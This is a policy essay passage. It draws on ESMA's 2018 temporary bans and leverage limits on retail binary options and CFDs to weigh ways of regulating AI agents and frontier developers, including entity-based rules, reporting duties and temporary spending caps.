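National regulators had found that 74% to 89% of retail CFD accounts typically lost money, with average losses per investor of €1,600 to €29,000, according to ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018). Latham & Watkins' *First Use of ESMA Temporary Product Intervention Measures* reported that ESMA's proposals drew almost 18,500 responses. ESMA banned the sale of binary options to retail customers from July 2018. From August, it limited leverage on retail CFDs to 30 to 1 for major currencies and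 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies. Customers could no longer lose more than the money in their CFD account, and each provider had to publish the share of its retail accounts that lost money.

Regulators could ban binary options without first settling whether they were investments or gambling. BaFin, the German regulator, cited their similarity to gambling as one reason for the ban. The short duration of the ban by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, helped it correct a mistake. When ESMA first renewed the ban, it exempted some longer-term binary options that came with a prospectus and gave the provider no stake in the customer's losses.

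ESMA (2020) reported that the EU no longer had an authorised retail market in binary options. CFD trading, customers' costs and the number of accounts that went into debt all fell. The share of accounts making a profit stayed about the same. ESMA let its measures lapse in July 2019, after nearly every national regulator had adopted permanent ones.

Two studies compared customers covered by the limits with customers elsewhere. Eliner (2022), in *Essays on the Behavior and Performance of Retail Investors*, found that the limits raised monthly returns by 0.052 percentage points, or about €5 on a €10,000 portfolio, mainly by reducing transaction costs. The benefit was larger for traders who did not understand leverage. Pelster (2022), in *The leverage substitution*, also found better returns and less risk overall, but investors made up for some of the lost leverage by choosing more volatile shares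 and trading cryptocurrencies more often. This shift was strongest among heavy users of leverage who had been doing worst.

Some customers moved to offshore firms. Euromoney's *Europe's retail FX CFD ban 'ineffective' before being scrapped* reported little evidence that ESMA had done more than push business offshore. The two studies are good evidence against that claim for people who kept trading with the brokers concerned, but they cannot show how customers fared after moving to an unregulated firm. Other customers asked their brokers to reclassify them as professionals, whom the limits did not protect. ESMA was also watching whether firms would sell similar bets under other names.

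A regulator might temporarily cap what an AI agent can spend while its developer fixes a fault. But regulators can impose such restrictions only within their existing remit. The European Securities and Markets Authority can act only on financial products and practices, and in 2017 it concluded that its powers did not cover fund managers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has comparable powers over authorised firms, so it could restrict a bank's agent but not the same agent from an unauthorised developer.

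ESMA's evidence came from customers who had already lost money, so it did not act early either. A precautionary ban would be quicker, but the regulator would have little evidence to defend it, and a mistaken ban would deprive honest sellers of their income for months.

### Regulating the developer and not the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on advanced AI apply to large developers as firms. Their illustrative rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to spend that much this year. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

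One argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that rules about models quickly become outdated. Soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from using more computation to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used too little compute for the bill to cover it. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators can track a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

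If dangerous abilities triggered regulation, a company could avoid it by not looking for them. Some risks also do not come from any one model. For example, a developer might fail to protect a secret training method from spies, or let a capable agent work alongside a weaker model that can provide information about biological weapons.

Regular reports from each large developer would be simpler than a report on every new model, which would require somebody to decide whether a fine-tuned or updated version counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that each large developer disclose at regular intervals any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, including in models it has not released, and report big decisions in between. Nobody would then have to decide whether each version of an agent updated every month is a new model.

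Financial regulation is the main precedent for rules that apply before a product has been classified, and its record is mixed. GE Capital shrank under firm-level supervision until it no longer needed that supervision, but AIG also had a supervisor and still needed a government rescue in 2008. California's SB 53 is the nearest example in AI, because its heaviest duties depend partly on a developer's revenue. It has not been in force long enough to measure its effects.

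A developer could try to stay below $1 billion by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, for example by having three sister companies spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that a sudden split would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule is harder to apply to small companies. Suppose a start-up spends $20 million connecting another company's model to its customers' bank accounts and attracts 5 million users. It is still far below the rule's threshold. If the start-up uses the model through an API, the law could require the large developer to watch for misuse and cut the start-up off. If it downloaded the model, the developer can do neither. The start-up might still need a financial licence, because Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want their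 rule to replace every other law. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous abilities that spread to many smaller firms.

Caputo (2025) suggests that regulators can follow large developers partly because big training runs need visible resources and produce roughly predictable advances, and that this way of making progress may be ending. A test based on all research spending handles that change better than a compute threshold, as long as the most capable models remain expensive to develop. Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments suggest that they are still expensive for now.

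### Early warning and the burden on harmless products

The table compares how soon each approach could reveal a risk with how much harmless activity it would affect.

| Approach | When it could reveal a risk | Burden on harmless activity | Who could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Within months of launch | Light, but on many products | Companies that do not file |
| Approval before sale | Before launch, if reviewers recognise it | Heavy, on every product covered | Sellers of close substitutes |
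| Temporary ban | Usually after people have lost money | Heavy, but on few products and for a short time | Offshore sellers |
| Rules for large developers | Possibly during development | Moderate, on a handful of firms | Small firms using others' models |

Requiring approval could give the earliest warning, but only about risks that a reviewer can foresee from an application, and many of an agent's risks depend on how people use it. Rules for large developers are the better way to learn about a dangerous model before release, and they do not apply to universities and start-ups. However, regulators would learn little from them about a popular agent from a small company. A reporting rule based on users or payments would cover that agent.

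Reporting cannot prevent harm by itself, so it works best when a regulator also has the power to act. Suppose quarterly reports show that users disputed 0.1% of an agent's payments in the spring and 2% in the summer. The regulator could cap each payment at £50 for three months while the developer looked for the cause. The cap would also inconvenience the users behind the other 98% of payments, but only temporarily, and the next report would show whether the developer's fix had worked.
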